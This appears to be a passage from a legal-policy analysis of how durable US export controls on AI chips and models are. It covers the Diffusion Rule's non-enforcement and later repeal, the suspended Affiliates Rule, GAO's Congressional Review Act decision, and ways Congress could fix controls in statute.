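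Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 is even more limited. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and has no penalty. Its one potentially lasting effect is to give the President's science adviser until late November to draft a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. The chip controls would not be affected, because they depend on performance thresholds, not on the technology's name.

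On the same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included commitments to internal controls and outside audits. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies have since promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent committee by 31 January 2027. They can abandon those promises without breaking any law. Both orders appear to have still been in force in early December 2026.

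### Five controls and who ended them

It is fairer to compare these orders with the controls that officials have imposed under ECRA than with the statute itself, because Congress, not the president, passes statutes.

| Measure | Instrument | Life | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | Regulation | October 2022 to the present | Nobody, though BIS has changed them repeatedly |
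| Presumption of denial for H200-class chips bound for China | License review policy in a regulation | October 2022 to January 2026 | BIS, after the President announced the change |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | 22 months in the regulations, never enforced | BIS, by press release in May 2025 and by regulation in November 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule | Regulation | 42 days in force, then suspended | BIS, under a trade deal with China |
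| License requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter | 18 days | The Commerce Secretary, by letter |
| Biden's AI order, for comparison | Executive order | Less than 15 months | President Trump, by executive order |

The chip controls on China are the best evidence for durability. A year after BIS introduced them, it issued a package that kept and widened the license requirements for the whole of China, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg relayed press reports that updates would follow at least once a year. The controls then survived a change of president and party. In June 2026 a proposed House amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), called semiconductor controls "a bipartisan priority across multiple administrations". The amendment's sponsor wanted more controls and so had reason to say this, but the history of the controls supports the claim.

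The Diffusion Rule makes it hard to credit the statute for the survival of the China controls. The same agency wrote both under the same Act and the same president, but Trump's officials kept the China controls and dropped the Diffusion Rule, which they thought would hurt American sales to other countries. The difference was political support. A safety measure would need the same kind of support, which would be harder to win if the measure restrained American companies or friendly countries.

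Even the China controls have been loosened. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received 25 percent, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS published the new review policy on 15 January 2026. The license requirement did not change, so the October 2022 controls were still in the regulations even while Commerce was approving large sales to China.

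The Affiliates Rule shows how a control can become something to trade. The Entity List traditionally covered only the companies that BIS named, so an unlisted subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Stakes held by different listed parties were added together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another, which would be covered.

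The Affiliates Rule was in effect from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then suspended it for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension as part of an exchange in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths.

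The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS neither withdrew nor revised the rule, which will return when the extension runs out unless BIS acts again. An advantage of this design is that officials who want to keep the rule out of force have to make that decision publicly each time the suspension is due to expire.

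The gap matters for safety, though. Suppose BIS put a Brazilian laboratory on the Entity List for training a model above an agreed limit. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the laboratory's wholly owned subsidiary in Chile could order chips in its own name, unless BIS listed it too or the supplier knew that the chips were for the parent. A suspension agreed over China's rare earths would then have weakened the penalty for a company with no connection to China.

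**The letter to Anthropic** was in force for the shortest time, but that is weaker evidence of fragility. Lutnick withdrew it after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and made promises, and he kept the right to reinstate it. A temporary measure that ends when the company has dealt with the problem may have done its job. But the letter gives no one, in the US or abroad, assurance that the next dangerous model will be treated the same way.

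A regulation issued under ECRA can disappear sooner than an executive order. Biden's order was in force longer than either the Affiliates Rule or the Diffusion Rule was active. The sample is small, though, and other controls now under ECRA carried over from the older law and have lasted for decades.

### How the Diffusion Rule ended

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

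Many people treated the BIS press release as the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that Commerce had rescinded the rule, and Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, told clients the same. But BIS "announced" a rescission in the web version of the press release and "initiated" one in the PDF. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported a rescission in its headline, but explained in the text that BIS had announced only a plan to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* expected a formal notice "shortly".

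The notice came 18 months later, in the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule deleted all but a few of the Diffusion Rule's provisions from the regulations. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it removed the worldwide licensing framework. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS said in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

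So the date depends on whether the question is about enforcement or legality. BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, but whether an unlicensed shipment to India was legal remained unclear until November 2026. During those 18 months, Commerce could have revived the rule by reversing an instruction to its staff, without publishing a new regulation. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a company that shipped in 2025 was relying on a press release for protection from a later administration. If penalized, the company would have to go to court, which would probably sympathize because the company had relied on the government's announcement.

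ArentFox Schiff (2025), another law firm, worried that both the Diffusion Rule and the Affiliates Rule might "lurk" in the regulations and confuse exporters, which is a drawback of dropping controls without repealing them.

### What GAO decided

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, according to Pillsbury. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect, and Commerce had not submitted the press release. Once a rule is submitted, Congress has 60 days to use a fast procedure for disapproving it. If a disapproval resolution becomes law, the rule has no force.

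GAO answered on 12 May 2026, in decision B-337935, that the Congressional Review Act did not apply to the rescission BIS had announced. The rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. GAO treated the announced policy of not enforcing the rule differently, because BIS had already put it into practice.

GAO then considered whether that policy met the definition of a rule, which the Act borrows from the Administrative Procedure Act. The press release was an agency statement that applied to every exporter, had future effect, and changed official policy. It was therefore a rule unless one of the Act's exceptions applied.

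Two exceptions clearly did not apply, since the policy did not concern a single company or internal personnel matters. The contested exception covers rules about an agency's own procedures that do not "substantially affect the rights or obligations" of outsiders. Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited earlier GAO decisions on the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting illegal border crossings and on the end of a program that returned migrants to Mexico. GAO replied that in those cases officials had changed how they applied the law, but the law that determined people's rights had stayed the same. Here Commerce had set aside a whole regulation, including its license requirements, reporting duties and exceptions.

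GAO found a closer precedent in its decision from January 2026. The agency that supervises credit unions had announced in a press statement that some of them no longer had to report income from overdraft fees, and GAO had held that this, too, was a rule. GAO also cited Commerce's claim that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which a purely internal matter would not have had.

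Commerce also argued that a press release that starts a process cannot be final, citing the test courts use to decide when someone may sue an agency. GAO rejected that test because the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress, not lawsuits. GAO held that the press release was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

The reasoning is persuasive because, if a regulation that nobody enforces has no practical effect, announcing that nobody will enforce it is much the same as repealing it. But the decision changed little. GAO cannot make an agency comply, and most courts have read the Congressional Review Act as giving them no power to intervene. The Senate has treated decisions like this one as starting the period for considering a disapproval resolution, which needs only a simple majority there. Such a resolution would then have gone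 to Trump, who would have had to sign a rejection of his own policy. Even if enacted, it could not have forced Commerce to bring enforcement cases.

The decision exposes a gap in ECRA. The Act requires notice to two congressional committees before anyone amends the EAR, but BIS stopped applying the regulation without amending its text.

Congress could have ended the Diffusion Rule more permanently through the Congressional Review Act. In early 2025 it still had time to disapprove the rule, and Trump would presumably have signed the resolution. BIS could then not have issued a rule "substantially the same" without a new law. The administration instead repealed the rule through a regulation, which left its successors free to bring it back the same way.

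### Quick to impose, quick to drop

Ordinary rulemaking procedures make it harder for a new administration to repeal a safety rule. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain the final version. They must do the same to repeal a rule, and a court can reject the repeal if the reasons are poor. In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held the repeal unlawful because the agency had not properly considered requiring airbags alone.

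ECRA exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking procedures and the court review that goes with them. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) cites the exemption as the reason BIS could extend the suspension without notice or a waiting period. BIS stated that it had not considered the comments it had received on the Affiliates Rule for the extension.

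The exemption makes export law attractive in an emergency, because BIS could restrict a newly dangerous chip or model without waiting for public comment. It also leaves people who relied on a control with little legal recourse when BIS lifts it. An insurer could sue to save the seatbelt rule, but a research group that thought a limit on computing power was preventing a catastrophe would have trouble showing that it had a right to sue. Even if it could, ECRA would block the argument that BIS had given bad reasons.

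BIS can impose and lift controls quickly, but the effects of lifting one are harder to reverse. If BIS suspended a limit on foreign clusters for a year, a company could import 50,000 H100s and finish five training runs of 10²⁶ operations, at 66 days each, before the limit returned. Even if BIS restored the limit on schedule, the chips would still be abroad and the models would still exist.

If the United States asked Malaysia to accept a permanent limit in return for access to chips, Malaysia would want to know how long the United States would keep its side of the deal. An offer that depends on a regulation lasts only until the President decides to end it. Malaysia might still accept, since it could leave too, but neither government would then have much reason to give up anything hard to get back.

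### What Congress could fix in place

Congress can write an export control into statute, as it did after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, when it suspended licenses to sell police equipment to China. The suspension became law in February 1990 and is still in force. It has outlasted the 1979 Act it relied on, and six presidents have left it in place. The law lets a president lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest. Presidents used the same waiver several times in the 1990s to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites, but not to reopen the general trade in police equipment.

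The chip measures in this year's defense bill would similarly put a license requirement into ECRA itself, but a license requirement alone would not have prevented the change for H200s. To hold a control in place, Congress would also have to specify how applications are decided, such as by a ban or a presumption of denial, and who may waive that rule and on what grounds.

The embargo on Cuba shows that a president can change much of a restriction written into statute if the law leaves him the discretion to do so. In 1996 Congress wrote the existing embargo regulations into law so that no president could simply repeal them. But those regulations already allowed the government to issue licenses, and President Obama used that power to permit a good deal of travel and trade while the embargo remained in place.

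Another approach is to require congressional review before officials loosen a control. A 2017 sanctions law requires the President to report to Congress before easing certain sanctions on Russia, and gives Congress 30 days, or 60 in the summer, to object. In December 2018 the Treasury told Congress it intended to lift sanctions on companies linked to the oligarch Oleg Deripaska. The next month the House voted 362 to 53 to object, and 57 senators agreed, three short of the number needed. The sanctions on the companies ended that month. Had the law required Congress to approve the change, those votes would have kept the sanctions in place.

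Writing a control into statute makes it harder to update when technology changes quickly. If Congress had frozen the chip thresholds of October 2022, Nvidia could have kept selling the A800 and H800 to China, because BIS would have had no power to tighten the thresholds a year later. A better design would let BIS tighten a control by itself but require it to go to Congress, or wait for a set period, before loosening one. Even then, if a limit on model access turned out to keep a defensive tool from allied hospitals and banks, BIS would have to wait to correct it.

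A statute's wording cannot make the executive branch enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law with bipartisan support that clearly barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. He extended that instruction several times during the year, and TikTok kept running.

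Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for almost a month, until the Attorney General assured them in writing that they would not be liable. An unenforced statute can still deter a careful company, because a later government might collect the fines. Congress could strengthen that deterrent by letting parties outside the executive branch, such as state governments or competitors that had obeyed the rule, sue violators. ECRA does not allow such suits.
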